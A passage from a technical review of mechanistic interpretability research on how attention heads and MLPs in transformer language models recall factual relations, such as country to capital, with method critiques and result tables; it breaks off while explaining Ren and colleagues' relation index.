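Finding one pair in a table of 2.5 billion entries doesn't show that a head maps countries to capitals in general. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, therefore test many pairs at once. Their method is called MAPS, short for Mapping Attention head ParameterS. For a relation R with a set D of example pairs, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), they score each head by

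`score_R = share of pairs (s, t) in D for which t is among the top k entries in row s of M`

They usually set k to 10, but use 25 for the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of each word. If a head has the right capital in the top ten for 20 of 43 countries, its score is 0.47. They also search for heads that suppress an object, by looking for the capital among the lowest entries in the row.

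In most models, Elhelo and Geva first pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP, which brings the input closer to what later heads receive. The score therefore doesn't depend on the head's weights alone, and a high score could partly reflect an association in that MLP.

They tested 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. Most of the relations, such as copying a word, translating it, finding its first letter or forming its past tense, are not facts about named entities. The table lists the five relations they classify as knowledge, with the number of heads scoring at least 0.15 and the highest score in brackets.

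| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 60 (0.98) | 31 (0.97) | 26 (0.87) |
| Country to language | 50 (0.75) | 30 (0.86) | 28 (0.67) |
| Thing to its category, e.g. tiger to animal | 17 (0.43) | 19 (0.74) | 13 (0.52) |
| Product to company | 24 (0.65) | not tested | 3 (0.36) |
| Worker to workplace, e.g. chef to kitchen | 10 (0.31) | 8 (0.29) | 5 (0.31) |

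The best heads for capitals cover nearly all 43 countries in the test, but a head needs the right capital in its top ten for only seven of them to pass. Still, trained heads pass far more often than random matrices with similar statistics. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed for at least one relation, compared with 5 random matrices. In the other models, no random matrix passed.

#### Do the weights predict what the heads add?

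Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short texts such as "This is a document about England" and scored each head on whether its output had "London" among its top tokens. They correlated this score with the one computed from the weights, across all heads. For capitals in GPT-2 XL, the correlation was 0.98 when each head could attend only to the country, and 0.88 when it could attend to the whole text. For products and companies in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was below 0.5, but the highest score of any head was only 0.18.

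The weights also predicted the outputs fairly well for subjects with several tokens. The researchers tested 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, and in 53 of them the correlation was higher than for single-token subjects or at most 0.05 lower. The approach isn't limited to countries with one-token names, though these relations are simpler than most facts about people or buildings.

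A score computed from a head's OV weights predicts what the head adds if it attends to the subject, but not whether it will attend to it. For example, head L8H11 in GPT-2 Small scores 0.88 for copying names, but on texts such as "This is a document about John", it ranked the name first only 23% of the time. This rose to 92% when the text began with examples of copied names.

#### Removing the heads

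Elhelo and Geva also tested whether the models need these heads. They set the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero at the final position and measured how often the model still gave the right answer. As a baseline, they removed the same number of other, randomly chosen heads.

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without these heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
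| GPT-2 XL, country to capital | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 XL, product to company | 73 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, product to company | 59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Removing the heads that MAPS finds has a large effect on recall of capitals in every model, but little effect on recall of languages and products in Llama-3.1 70B. Other heads or MLPs may supply these answers, or backup heads may compensate. The answers may also come from heads that MAPS would miss because their mappings only work on enriched vectors.

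The random heads came from the whole model, while the relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. This makes the baseline easier to beat than it looks, because early heads may matter less at the final position. Matching the random heads by layer would have been a stricter test.

It is also unclear how specific the heads are to one relation. The researchers checked that removing them did less damage to other tasks, and in GPT-2 XL the control task for capitals was unaffected (0.71 before, 0.72 after). But they only used control relations that shared less than 15% of their heads with the relation being tested, and no control task met their conditions for country to language in GPT-2 XL. The experiment therefore shows that the heads for capitals are not needed for every task, but it doesn't show that they can distinguish a country's capital from other facts about the country.

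#### Searching without a list of relations

MAPS only finds relations that a researcher thought to include, so Elhelo and Geva also started from individual heads and looked for what each one does. They selected the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head's OV matrix enlarges the most, listed the top five outputs for each token, and had GPT-4o describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. Human annotators judged that it was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of the cases they checked.

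Some of these patterns would be hard to predict. A head in layer 15 of Pythia 6.9B links people to a period, mapping "Roosevelt" to "1943" and "1941", "Napoleon" to "1800" and "Edison" to "1920". This isn't a standard relation in factual datasets. A head in layer 22 maps medical terms to parts of the body, such as "retinal" to "eye", but it also maps "scalp" to "brain".

### Two heads for capitals in GPT-2 Small

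Lv and colleagues studied L9H8 and L10H0, the two heads in GPT-2 Small that gave the correct capital the most support under path patching. Both attend mainly to the country's name. The more strongly they attend to it, the more their output points towards the name's unembedding vector, with correlations of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. Both heads therefore carry "France" to the final position of "The capital of France is".

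L9H8 also does part of the mapping. When Lv and colleagues multiplied the vector at the country's name by the head's OV matrix and applied the unembedding, the correct capitals appeared among the top five tokens. They then replaced the vector with the country's raw embedding, and the matrix still produced some of the capitals. At least for those countries, the association doesn't depend on enrichment by earlier layers.

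Lv and colleagues found no such mapping in the OV matrix of L10H0. The head is active on many other tasks, including ones where the model has to rely on examples in the prompt, while L9H8 responds mainly to countries. They describe L10H0 as an amplifier for L9H8, or for whichever answer is already strong in the residual stream, so it may do more than carry the country's name.

A head that only supplies "France" can still contribute to "Paris" in a path-patching test, because the test lets later MLPs respond to the head's changed output. If an MLP turns "France" into "Paris", as Lv and colleagues propose, the effect measured for the head includes both steps. Path patching shows that the model uses L10H0 to predict the capital, but the head's OV matrix shows that the mapping from country to capital probably happens elsewhere.

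### Using a head as a probe

The formula for a head's contribution can also be grouped differently:

`A · x_s · (W_OV u_t)`

For a given head and token, W_OV u_t is a fixed vector with as many entries as the subject's vector. When the token is "Italy", the dot product of the two vectors measures how strongly the subject's vector encodes "Italy", as far as this head can detect it. W_OV u_t therefore acts as a linear probe, which researchers normally train to test whether a vector contains some piece of information. Here the probe's weights come from the model itself, so they need no separate training.

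Chughtai and colleagues used heads of Pythia-2.8b as probes, such as L21H9 for sports and L17H2 for countries. To find out which sport L21H9 would extract for an athlete, you can multiply the athlete's vector by the head's OV matrix and compare the resulting logits for sports such as "basketball", "baseball" and "soccer". The attention weight scales these logits equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and you could run the probe even on a prompt that never mentions sport.

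A trained probe may detect information that the model never uses, but information that a head's OV matrix picks up can reach the output through that head when it attends to the subject. An OV matrix used as a probe can only make the distinctions that its head makes. L22H17 extracts basketball and no other sport, so it could identify basketball players but couldn't tell a footballer from a tennis player.

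### Fitting one linear map to a whole relation

With its attention weights fixed, a head applies a linear map to the subject's vector. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether this holds for the whole path from the subject's vector to the final vector, through all the heads and MLPs in between. For each relation r, they fitted one matrix and one constant vector:

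`o ≈ β · x_s W_r + b_r`

Here x_s is the vector at the last subject token after some middle layer, and o is the final vector that the unembedding turns into the answer.

They obtained W_r from the model's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each number in o changes when a number in x_s changes slightly. They averaged the Jacobians for eight subjects, such as Miles Davis and Carol Jantsch for "plays the instrument", and computed b_r from the same examples. The factor β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for the derivatives underestimating the size of the real changes.

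#### Which relations are linear?

The researchers tested the map on new subjects by measuring how often its top token matched the full model's, which they call faithfulness. Their 47 relations cover facts, common sense, grammar and social biases such as the assumed gender of a profession. In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 59% and was above 60% for almost half of the relations. With β set to zero, the formula gives the same answer for every subject, and this baseline still matched the model 17% of the time.

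Faithfulness varied widely across relations. It was about 85% for country to capital and about 80% for an athlete's sport, but only 41% to 46% for a person's occupation. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6%, even though GPT-J named dozens of CEOs correctly. The relations with the worst results tend to have people or companies as objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

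The map also did much worse on the subject's raw embedding than on its vector from a middle layer, so for most facts, much of what the model needs is in the enriched vector. L9H8's ability to produce capitals from raw embeddings may be an exception for common words with strong associations, although MAPS suggests that such exceptions are easy to find for countries.

#### Changing the subject's vector

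A linear map might match the model's answers without describing how the model gets them. Hernandez and colleagues therefore used the map in reverse, to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet":

`Δx_s = (o_guitar − o_trumpet) W_r†`

W_r† is an approximate inverse of W_r that keeps only its strongest directions, because a full inverse would mostly amplify noise. In one example, o_guitar came from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens. After Δx_s was added to the vector for Miles Davis, GPT-J completed "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Such edits made the new object the top answer in 81% of cases on average.

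The edits succeed more often than the map predicts the answer (81% against 59%), which makes them weaker evidence for linearity. After the edit, the model's own heads and MLPs produce the answer, so the edit only has to move the vector close enough to a guitarist's. The researchers also chose the layer and number of directions that gave the best edits for each relation.

#### From heads to a relation's map

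A simplified case shows how such a map could arise from heads. If the attention weights stayed fixed, no MLP or later head changed the result, and all information travelled directly from the subject to the final position, the map for a relation would be a weighted sum of OV matrices (ignoring normalisation):

`W_r = Σ_h A_h · W_OV(h)`

If the relation affects how strongly each head attends to the subject, it changes the mixture of matrices, so each relation would have a different map.

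In a real model, W_r also includes the effects of later MLPs on the heads' output and of indirect paths through other tokens. A relation can therefore be linear even if no head contains the mapping, and a head can store some of a relation's facts even if the relation as a whole isn't linear. High faithfulness for capitals is consistent with the evidence on individual heads but doesn't show which heads are involved.

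### What one OV matrix can't do

#### Few dimensions for many objects

W_V compresses the subject's vector to the head's dimension, so the rank of W_OV can't exceed that dimension. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream has 1,600 dimensions and a head has 64, so a head responds to at most 64 independent directions in the subject's vector, and 64 numbers determine everything it adds to the logits of 50,000 tokens.

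A head with 64 output dimensions can still give more than 64 different answers. For example, a head with two dimensions could have outputs for twelve capitals arranged like the hours on a clock, with an unembedding column of length 1 in each direction. If the output has length 1 and points at twelve o'clock, the capital there gets a logit of 1.0, those at one and eleven get 0.87, and the one at six gets −1.0. Any of the twelve can get the highest logit, but its neighbours' logits are always close behind. With 64 dimensions there is much more room, but a head with hundreds of mappings still can't set every logit independently.

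#### Related facts arrive together

The neighbours in a real model are often related words. L9H8 in GPT-2 Small raises both "France" and "Paris", and L23H22 in Pythia-2.8b raises both "Italy" and "Rome". Low rank is one cause of this, but related words may also have similar unembedding columns, and the subject's vector already contains many related facts.

Many heads also serve quite different relations. Of the GPT-2 XL heads for which Elhelo and Geva found a function, 38% performed functions in more than one of their four categories, such as knowledge and grammar. The share was 11% in Llama-3.1 70B, which has over four times as many heads. But it was just as low in Llama-3.1 8B, so the number of heads can't fully explain the difference.

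#### Many heads share a mapping

The mappings of the 60 heads for capitals in GPT-2 XL must overlap, because their scores range from just above the threshold to 0.98. So a single head can map a country to its capital without the model depending on it. Wang and colleagues' name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small are a similar case. MAPS identified all three of the main ones, along with 21 other heads that copy names, only six of which Wang and colleagues had listed as backups.

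Some heads implement similar relations because of the model's architecture. In the Llama-3.1 models, several heads use the same W_V but different W_O, so they extract the same information from the subject. Elhelo and Geva found that heads that share W_V often implement the same or similar relations.

#### Objects with several tokens

Like other researchers, Hernandez and colleagues score only the first token of the object, and MAPS leaves out objects with more than one token. For an answer like "New Zealand", a head at the final position may only need to make "New" more likely. The model predicts "Zealand" in the next step, when "New" is already in the text, and may use other heads to do so.

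A high logit for "New" doesn't show whether the head supports New Zealand, New York or New Delhi. The model sometimes completes the name correctly after an edit. When Hernandez and colleagues changed the singer Chris Martin's band, for example, GPT-J wrote "Foo Fighters" in full. But a head's contribution to the first token can't show where the rest of the name comes from.

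## How heads and MLPs add up to the answer

A head that attends to "Colosseum" tends to raise the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", so some other part of the model has to favor "Italy" when the answer should be a country. Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b does this by adding separate contributions. Some heads raise the logits of facts about the Colosseum, while other heads and the MLPs raise the logits of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest logit because both groups raise it.

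Lv and colleagues describe a different process, in which heads carry the subject's name to the final position and an MLP there turns it into the object. Their evidence is closer to the additive account than their description is.

### Two lists with one word in common

For each prompt, Chughtai and colleagues define two sets of candidate answers. S contains the objects that any relation links to the subject, and R contains the objects that the prompt's relation links to any subject. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", both sets include "basketball", but S also includes "NBA", "Lakers" and "USA", while R also includes "tennis", "golf" and "football".

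The table shows how this could work for the Colosseum, with made-up logits.

| Candidate | Support as a fact about the Colosseum | Support as a country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Italy" ties with "Rome" in one column and with "Spain" in the other, so neither column alone is enough to identify it. If these were the only four tokens, "Italy" would have a probability of 44% using either column alone and 78% using the total. Doubling every number would raise the 78% to 96%.

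Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must each directly raise the correct answer's logit, relative to the average over the vocabulary. Their effects on the other tokens must differ, which rules out two copies of the same head. Their combined effect must favour the correct answer, even if some components alone would raise another token's logit more.

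They speculate that models prefer this method because several shallow circuits are easier to learn than one long chain of steps. Slightly raising the scores of some wrong answers also does little harm, because the softmax exaggerates the lead of the answer with the highest total.

### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

To sort the heads, Chughtai and colleagues take the subject's and the relation's parts of each head's direct logit attribution (DLA) for the correct object, average each part over all prompts with the same relation, and compute the ratio:

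`ratio = average DLA from the subject tokens / average DLA from the relation tokens`

A head with a ratio above 10 is a subject head for that relation, one with a ratio below 1/10 is a relation head, and one in between is a mixed head. The same head can have different labels for different relations.

#### Subject heads and their misfires

Subject heads supply facts about the subject whatever the prompt asks. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still significantly raises the logit for "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this a misfire. It has little effect on the answer because the components that respond to "country" don't support "basketball", so its logit ends up below those of the answers they do support.

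Each subject head covers a fairly narrow category, which may not match any relation. Used as a probe, the sports head L21H9 gives "tennis" for Roger Federer, but "fight" for the Colosseum. L17H2 gives "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "Paris", "France" and "London" for the Eiffel Tower. For Michael Jordan, the country head L17H17 gives "Jordan" and "Nile", apparently because it responds to the surname as a country name.

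Misfires would also explain some odd entries in the model's final ranking. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays in the league called the", "United States" ranks seventh. For "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", "CBE", a British honour he held, ranks thirty-first.

#### Relation heads

Relation heads raise many possible answers and don't favour the correct one. On the Jordan prompt about sport, the strongest relation head raises "games" most, followed by "roles" and "role". "Soccer" is sixth, "violin" twenty-eighth and "basketball" thirty-first, so the head seems to raise words for anything people play.

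Some relation heads also contribute to several relations. L13H31 matters for both sports and countries, and on 10,000 CounterFact prompts its strongest outputs were mostly words for places and positions. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it raises the logits for sports because many sports can also begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium".

#### Mixed heads and MLPs

Mixed heads draw on both parts of the prompt, as L22H15 does in the Jordan example from the section on DLA. Their usefulness can vary a lot between subjects. From the word "Colosseum", L26H8 adds 0.963 to "Italy" and 1.110 to "Rome". On the Eiffel Tower prompt, it adds nearly 2 to both "Paris" and "France". On the Taj Mahal prompt, it still slightly favours "Paris", and "India" ranks below 22,000th among the tokens it raises. A head can therefore look important for country answers on average but contribute nothing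 when the answer is a particular country.

The MLPs at the final position behave much like relation heads but cover more words. On the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, their combined output most strongly raises "Niger", then "Burk" (the start of "Burkina Faso") and "Georgia". "France" isn't in the top fifty. Their direct effect hardly changes with the subject.

### How much each type contributes

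Chughtai and colleagues added up the contributions to the correct answer's logit across the whole dataset and attributed 18% to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLPs. Among the ten heads with the highest DLA on each prompt, 37% are subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

They also removed each type's direct contribution to the logits. They left the other paths unchanged so that later components couldn't compensate. The table shows how much the loss (the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability) increased.

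| Relation | Loss before | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
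| Is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |
| Is a product by the company of | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| Is from the country of | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |

A loss of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of about 0.60. Removing the subject heads for "is in the country of" raises the loss to 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.17. For sports, removing them lowers the probability only from about 0.51 to 0.45.

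The small effect partly reflects how the researchers sorted the heads, so it doesn't show that the model can name an athlete's sport without using the athlete's name. Of the ten heads with the highest DLA for sports, seven are mixed, two are subject heads and one is a relation head. For "is in the country of", four are mixed, four are subject heads and two are relation heads. Mixed heads also draw on the subject, so for sports they may fill the role that subject heads fill for countries.

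Removing the relation heads raises the loss more than removing the subject heads for six of the eight relations, even though the relation heads hardly help the model tell Italy from Spain. The loss compares the answer with the entire vocabulary, so it rises if the scores of all countries fall relative to words like "the".

#### What the percentages leave out

The four shares exclude several components that lower the answer's logit. Suppose the supporting components add 20 and the excluded ones subtract 8. An 18% share would then be 3.6, or 30% of the net total of 12. The shares are therefore better for comparing the four types than for measuring how much each contributes to the final logit.

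Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of 10 is somewhat arbitrary. On the Colosseum prompt, L26H8's support for "Italy" is 0.963 from the subject and 0.109 from the relation. That is a ratio of 8.8, so they class it as a mixed head, along with heads that draw about equally on both. If the boundary were 5, some of the 27% for mixed heads would move to the other two types.

All these figures come from 106 handmade prompts, with 6 to 15 subjects per relation and mostly common words as answers. The percentages are for Pythia-2.8b only, but the researchers also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b on the prompts about sports and countries.

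### Subject facts that arrive through the relation

Head L26H6 in Pythia-6.9b, described in an earlier section, attends only to "plays the sport of" but still favours the right sport for each player. Measured by DLA, it is the most important relation head for sports.

Chughtai and colleagues propose that this happens in two steps:

1. An earlier head at "sport" attends to "Jordan" and adds facts about him, including "basketball", to the vector there. Other components add many sports to the same vector.
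2. At the final position, L26H6 attends to "sport" and raises the logits of all these sports, with "basketball" ahead of the rest.

The addition still happens, but partly at "sport", before anything reaches the final position. L26H6 passes the test for a relation head but still depends on the subject.

In Pythia-2.8b, the relation heads depend on the subject much less. Patching the top five between subjects had no effect on average for sports facts. For countries, the correct answer didn't become less probable, but its lead over the other subject's country shrank slightly. If larger models rely more on indirect routes, the division into subject and relation heads will be less useful for them.

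### Passing the subject to an MLP

Lv and colleagues mostly studied GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, on prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". When they applied the logit lens at the final position, "France" became prominent at layer 9 and was still ahead of "Paris" after the attention heads of layer 10 had added their output. "Paris" overtook it when that layer's MLP added its output.

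One account divides the process into three stages. First, heads such as L9H8 and L10H0 bring "France" to the final position, though L9H8 also supplies some capitals. An MLP then amplifies or erases the outputs of individual heads. Finally, a deep MLP moves the residual stream from "France" towards "Paris", as if it applied a get_capital function to the country.

#### Describing an MLP with a regression

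To find out what an MLP does to each head's output, they approximated the MLP's output as a weighted sum:

`m ≈ b + Σ_h w_h · a_h + w_r · x`

Here m is the MLP's output at the final position, a_h is the output of head h in the same layer, and x is the residual stream entering the layer. Each weight w is a single number, and b is a constant vector meant to capture whatever the MLP contributes beyond rescaling its inputs. The researchers fitted the weights and b on their capital-city prompts, using the same values for every prompt.

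In layer 9, the weight for L9H11 is −0.64. A head's output is already in the residual stream, so this weight means that the MLP removes 64% of it. L9H8 has the highest weight in the layer, +0.08, and the only other positive weights are for L9H2 and the incoming stream. The MLP removes between 1% and 26% of the output of each of the other nine heads. L9H8 therefore gains relative to the others, but an 8% boost is modest for a step that Lv and colleagues say makes its output stand out.

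They tested the approximation by substituting it for the MLP outputs, which changed the average logit of the correct capital by only 0.07. They also report errors of under 2% in every layer, but this figure seems too low because they divide an average error per entry by the length of the whole vector. If the average is over the 768 entries of GPT-2 Small's vectors, as it usually would be, the reported 1% for layer 10 corresponds to an error of about 27% of the MLP output's length.

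#### A constant can't know the capital

For layer 10, they compared b with the direction from the country's unembedding vector to the capital's. Within the plane these two vectors span, the cosine similarity was 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. The full MLP output scored only 0.361. These values are less impressive than they would be in 768 dimensions, since about one in ten random directions in a plane would score at least 0.946. The similarity also doesn't measure how much of b lies in that plane.

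More importantly, b is the same vector for every country. It can't move the stream from "France" to "Paris" on one prompt and from "Japan" to "Tokyo" on another. It can only lower countries and raise capitals in general. Some invented logits for the France prompt show why this might be enough:

| Token | Before the MLP | Added by b | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| Paris | 9 | +1 | 10 |
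| Japan | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Tokyo | 4 | +1 | 5 |

The information that links France to Paris must come from somewhere other than b, such as L9H8, earlier layers, or the part of the MLP's output that the regression misses. "Paris" was already five points ahead of "Tokyo", and b didn't change that lead. The MLP still appears to convert "France" into "Paris" because "Paris" overtakes "France" at this layer.

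On this reading, b has the same effect as the MLPs in Pythia-2.8b, which raise the scores of many possible answers regardless of the subject. An MLP may well look up individual capitals too, but b can't be evidence of that because it is a constant vector.

#### Other models

The match between b and the direction from subject to object is weaker in some other cases, such as products and their developers in GPT-2 Small (0.635) and capitals in GPT-2 Medium (0.661). In GPT-2 Large, the capital first becomes slightly more probable than the country at layer 22, but Lv and colleagues place the function at layer 27, where the country's probability falls sharply and the match peaks at 0.821. Because they used the match to choose the layer, it is weaker evidence about what that layer does.

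In Llama-2-7B, the match is strong at layers 19 (0.88) and 22 (0.77). OPT-1.3B is an exception. On a prompt about England, its b in layer 20 points from "England" towards "not" (0.778) and hardly towards "London" (0.1). The researchers accept that MLPs need separate study for each model and sometimes for each prompt.

### The last layer lowers the answer

In the GPT-2 models, the correct capital's probability drops sharply in the final layer. Lv and colleagues traced the drop to that layer's attention heads and MLP. Most of the heads attend to the first token of the prompt, and some of them add common tokens such as "the" and "and". The MLP then moves the residual stream towards an average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text.

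In GPT-2 Small, the researchers partly reversed this large drop by making the last layer's heads attend only to the final position and subtracting b from the last MLP's output. Together, these changes raised the capital's final probability from 5.53% to 25.93%.

Heads L10H7 and L11H10 mainly suppress the name of the country, although they too look like suppressors of the answer under path patching. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* finds that the same heads behave similarly when a prompt contains a false answer.

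Lv and colleagues interpret the final drop as protection against overconfidence, since a confident wrong answer produces a large training loss. They call this hypothesis anecdotal because they could test the pull towards the average token only in the GPT-2 models. A simpler explanation may be that the low probability for "Paris" is an accurate estimate of what comes next in ordinary text, where "The capital of France is" can also continue with "not", "a" or "the". GPT-2 Small does favour words like "not" on these prompts.

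The pattern also changes with the model. In Llama-2-7B, the final layer's heads raise the correct answer on balance, but its MLP still lowers it. The base model gives the capital a probability of 29%, and the chat version gives it 77%.

### Which disagreements are real?

Geva and colleagues give a third account, in which the relation reaches the final position first and attention then extracts the matching fact. The three studies differ in almost every choice of method.

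| | Geva and colleagues | Chughtai and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | Pythia-2.8b | GPT-2 Small |
| Prompts | About 1,200 CounterFact queries per model | 106 prompts on ten relations, with the subject first | 225 prompts about capitals, with the relation first |
| Main measure | Whether a layer's output ranks the answer first | How much each component adds to the answer's logit | Path patching, logit lens and regression |
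| Main source of the object | Attention layers, sometimes MLPs | The sum of heads and MLPs | Deep MLPs, with some help from a head |

Geva and colleagues' extraction rates are compatible with both selective extraction and addition, because they scored the combined output of all heads in a layer. If one head raises "Italy" and "Rome" and another raises "Italy" and "Spain", the layer ranks "Italy" first even though neither head selected it. The main disagreement is over whether the relation controls which heads draw on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found little such control in Pythia-2.8b, while the later experiments on Llama and Qwen models suggest that it matters more there.

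Part of the difference from Lv and colleagues comes from word order. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" precedes "France", so the vector at "France" can already reflect the question, which it can't in "France has the capital city of". Lv and colleagues also tried "France's capital is" and found the same main heads and nearly the same match for b. But the country's probability at layer 9 fell from as much as 50% to 5%, and "located" became the most probable word there. The stage in which the model seems to hold the name "France" is much less visible with this wording.

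The studies also look for different tokens. Lv and colleagues track both the subject's name and the object, but Chughtai and colleagues score only objects, so their measure could easily miss a head that carries only the subject's name, such as "France".

#### Do the MLPs use the subject?

This disagreement is harder to explain away. Chughtai and colleagues found that the MLPs' direct effect hardly depends on the subject, although for some relations they have a subject-dependent effect through later components. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) gives evidence that MLPs use the subject directly. It studies questions with several right answers, such as a country's cities or an artist's songs, in models including Mistral-7B-Instruct.

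The experiment blocks the final position's attention to the subject and measures how the MLPs' outputs change. When the final position can attend to the subject, MLPs in later layers promote the answers more and suppress the subject's name more, so they respond to what attention brings from the subject. Showing that they also pick out the right answers would require a larger increase for France's cities than for other countries' cities. Without that comparison, part of the increase could be a general boost for cities.

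The division of work between attention and MLPs also varies between model families, and can vary within one. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* finds that early MLPs matter most in Llama 3.1-8B, as in GPT models, but early attention layers matter most in Llama 3.2-3B. The results from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-2.8b may therefore both be right.

### Roles that change during training

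A head's role can also change as the model trains. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed the 1,024 heads of OLMo-7B through 40 training snapshots and the finished model, using ten relations. They traced each prediction backwards, kept the heads whose contribution exceeded a threshold, and grouped heads by how widely the model used them rather than by which tokens the heads drew on.

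| Heads active in | First snapshot | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Text in general | 94 | 233 |
| Answers across one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Answers to particular facts | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The heads for particular facts changed most. Only a fifth of the fact-specific heads found in either the last snapshot or the finished model were found in both (an overlap of 0.2). However, the last snapshot was taken after 838 billion tokens of training and the finished model was trained on 2.7 trillion, so these changes happened over more than two thirds of training. A list of fact-specific heads from one checkpoint may still be a poor guide to a much later one.

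Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, trained existing models further on invented people with a birth date, city, university, major and employer. The middle and later layers learned to extract the new facts before the lower layers learned to enrich the subject's vector. A trained model performs these two steps in the opposite order. Extraction may develop first because a model that already has heads for cities and companies can reuse them for new people.

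### What a probe can find in the heads' outputs

If the answer depends on adding information about the subject to information about the relation, it should be possible to identify the prompt's relation from the heads' outputs. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested this by training linear probes on the internal vectors of three Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion).

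Each prompt contained a sentence with two names blanked out for the model to fill in. For example, the sentence might describe a woman as the wife of one person and the mother of another. The researchers recorded the heads' outputs just before the model produced the second name. After training on five examples of each relation, the probe had to choose between five relations, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

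| Input to the probe | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Each head's output, kept separate | 90–91% |
| The complete vector after attention | 75–87% |
| Each head's output from the first name only | 65% |
| The sum of the heads' outputs from the first name | 60% |

The gap between 90% and 65% fits the idea that much of the information about the relation comes from tokens other than the subject. But 65% is still far above chance, for several possible reasons. The relation may affect how strongly heads attend to the name. The kind of name is also a clue, since a prompt about a star is more likely to be about its constellation than its child. And in these prompts the full sentence comes before the name, so the name's vector can already contain information about the relation. It couldn't in "The Colosseum is in the country of", where the relation comes after the name.

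The probe may use information that the model ignores. It also receives each head's output separately, while the model adds those outputs together before any later layer can use them. The lower accuracy on the complete vector is therefore a better guide to what later layers could easily detect. Popovič and Färber stress that their scores for individual heads explain the probe's decisions, not the model's.

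With sixteen relations to choose from, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to between 67% and 72%. In Llama 3.1 8B, scores for individual relations ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to. The probes did better when a few heads supplied most of the evidence. They did worse on relations with many possible objects and on those whose subjects and objects tend to be linked in other ways. One possible reason for the lower scores is that several relations between the same two names overlap in the vector, so a linear probe has trouble separating them even if the model can still find the right object.

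## Heads that connect a subject and an object already in the prompt

Some prompts already contain both the subject and the object of a relation. To continue "I have a nice pen for writing. I can use it to", the model only has to connect "pen" with "writing". Ren and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "writing", and called them semantic induction heads.

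### The relation index

For a relation such as (pen, used for, writing), Ren and colleagues score each head in two steps. The first checks where the head attends. At some token j that comes after both items, the attention weight on "pen" (position s) must be more than 2.2 times the weight on any other token:

`A_js / max_{k≠s} A_jk > 2.2`

They count a case only if the ratio of the highest weight to the next highest is above the threshold of 2.2. If "pen" has a weight of 0.50 and the next highest is 0.20, the ratio is 2.5 and they count the case, but they would skip it if "pen" had a weight of 0.40, because the ratio would be 2.0. They chose 2.2 because larger ratios were rare, and thresholds of 2.0 and 2.5 gave similar heads for the grammatical relations.

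The second step checks what the head would add. They multiply a vector by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and apply a softmax over the whole vocabulary. This gives a probability p_k for each token k in the prompt so far, and the score is

`q_k = max(0, p_k − p̄)`

`relation index = q_o / Σ_k q_k`

Here p̄ is the average of p over the prompt's tokens, and o is the related item, "writing". The table shows an invented case with five prompt tokens.

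| Prompt token | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.02 | 0 |
| pen | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| for | 0.00 | 0 |
| writing | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| use | 0.02 | 0 |

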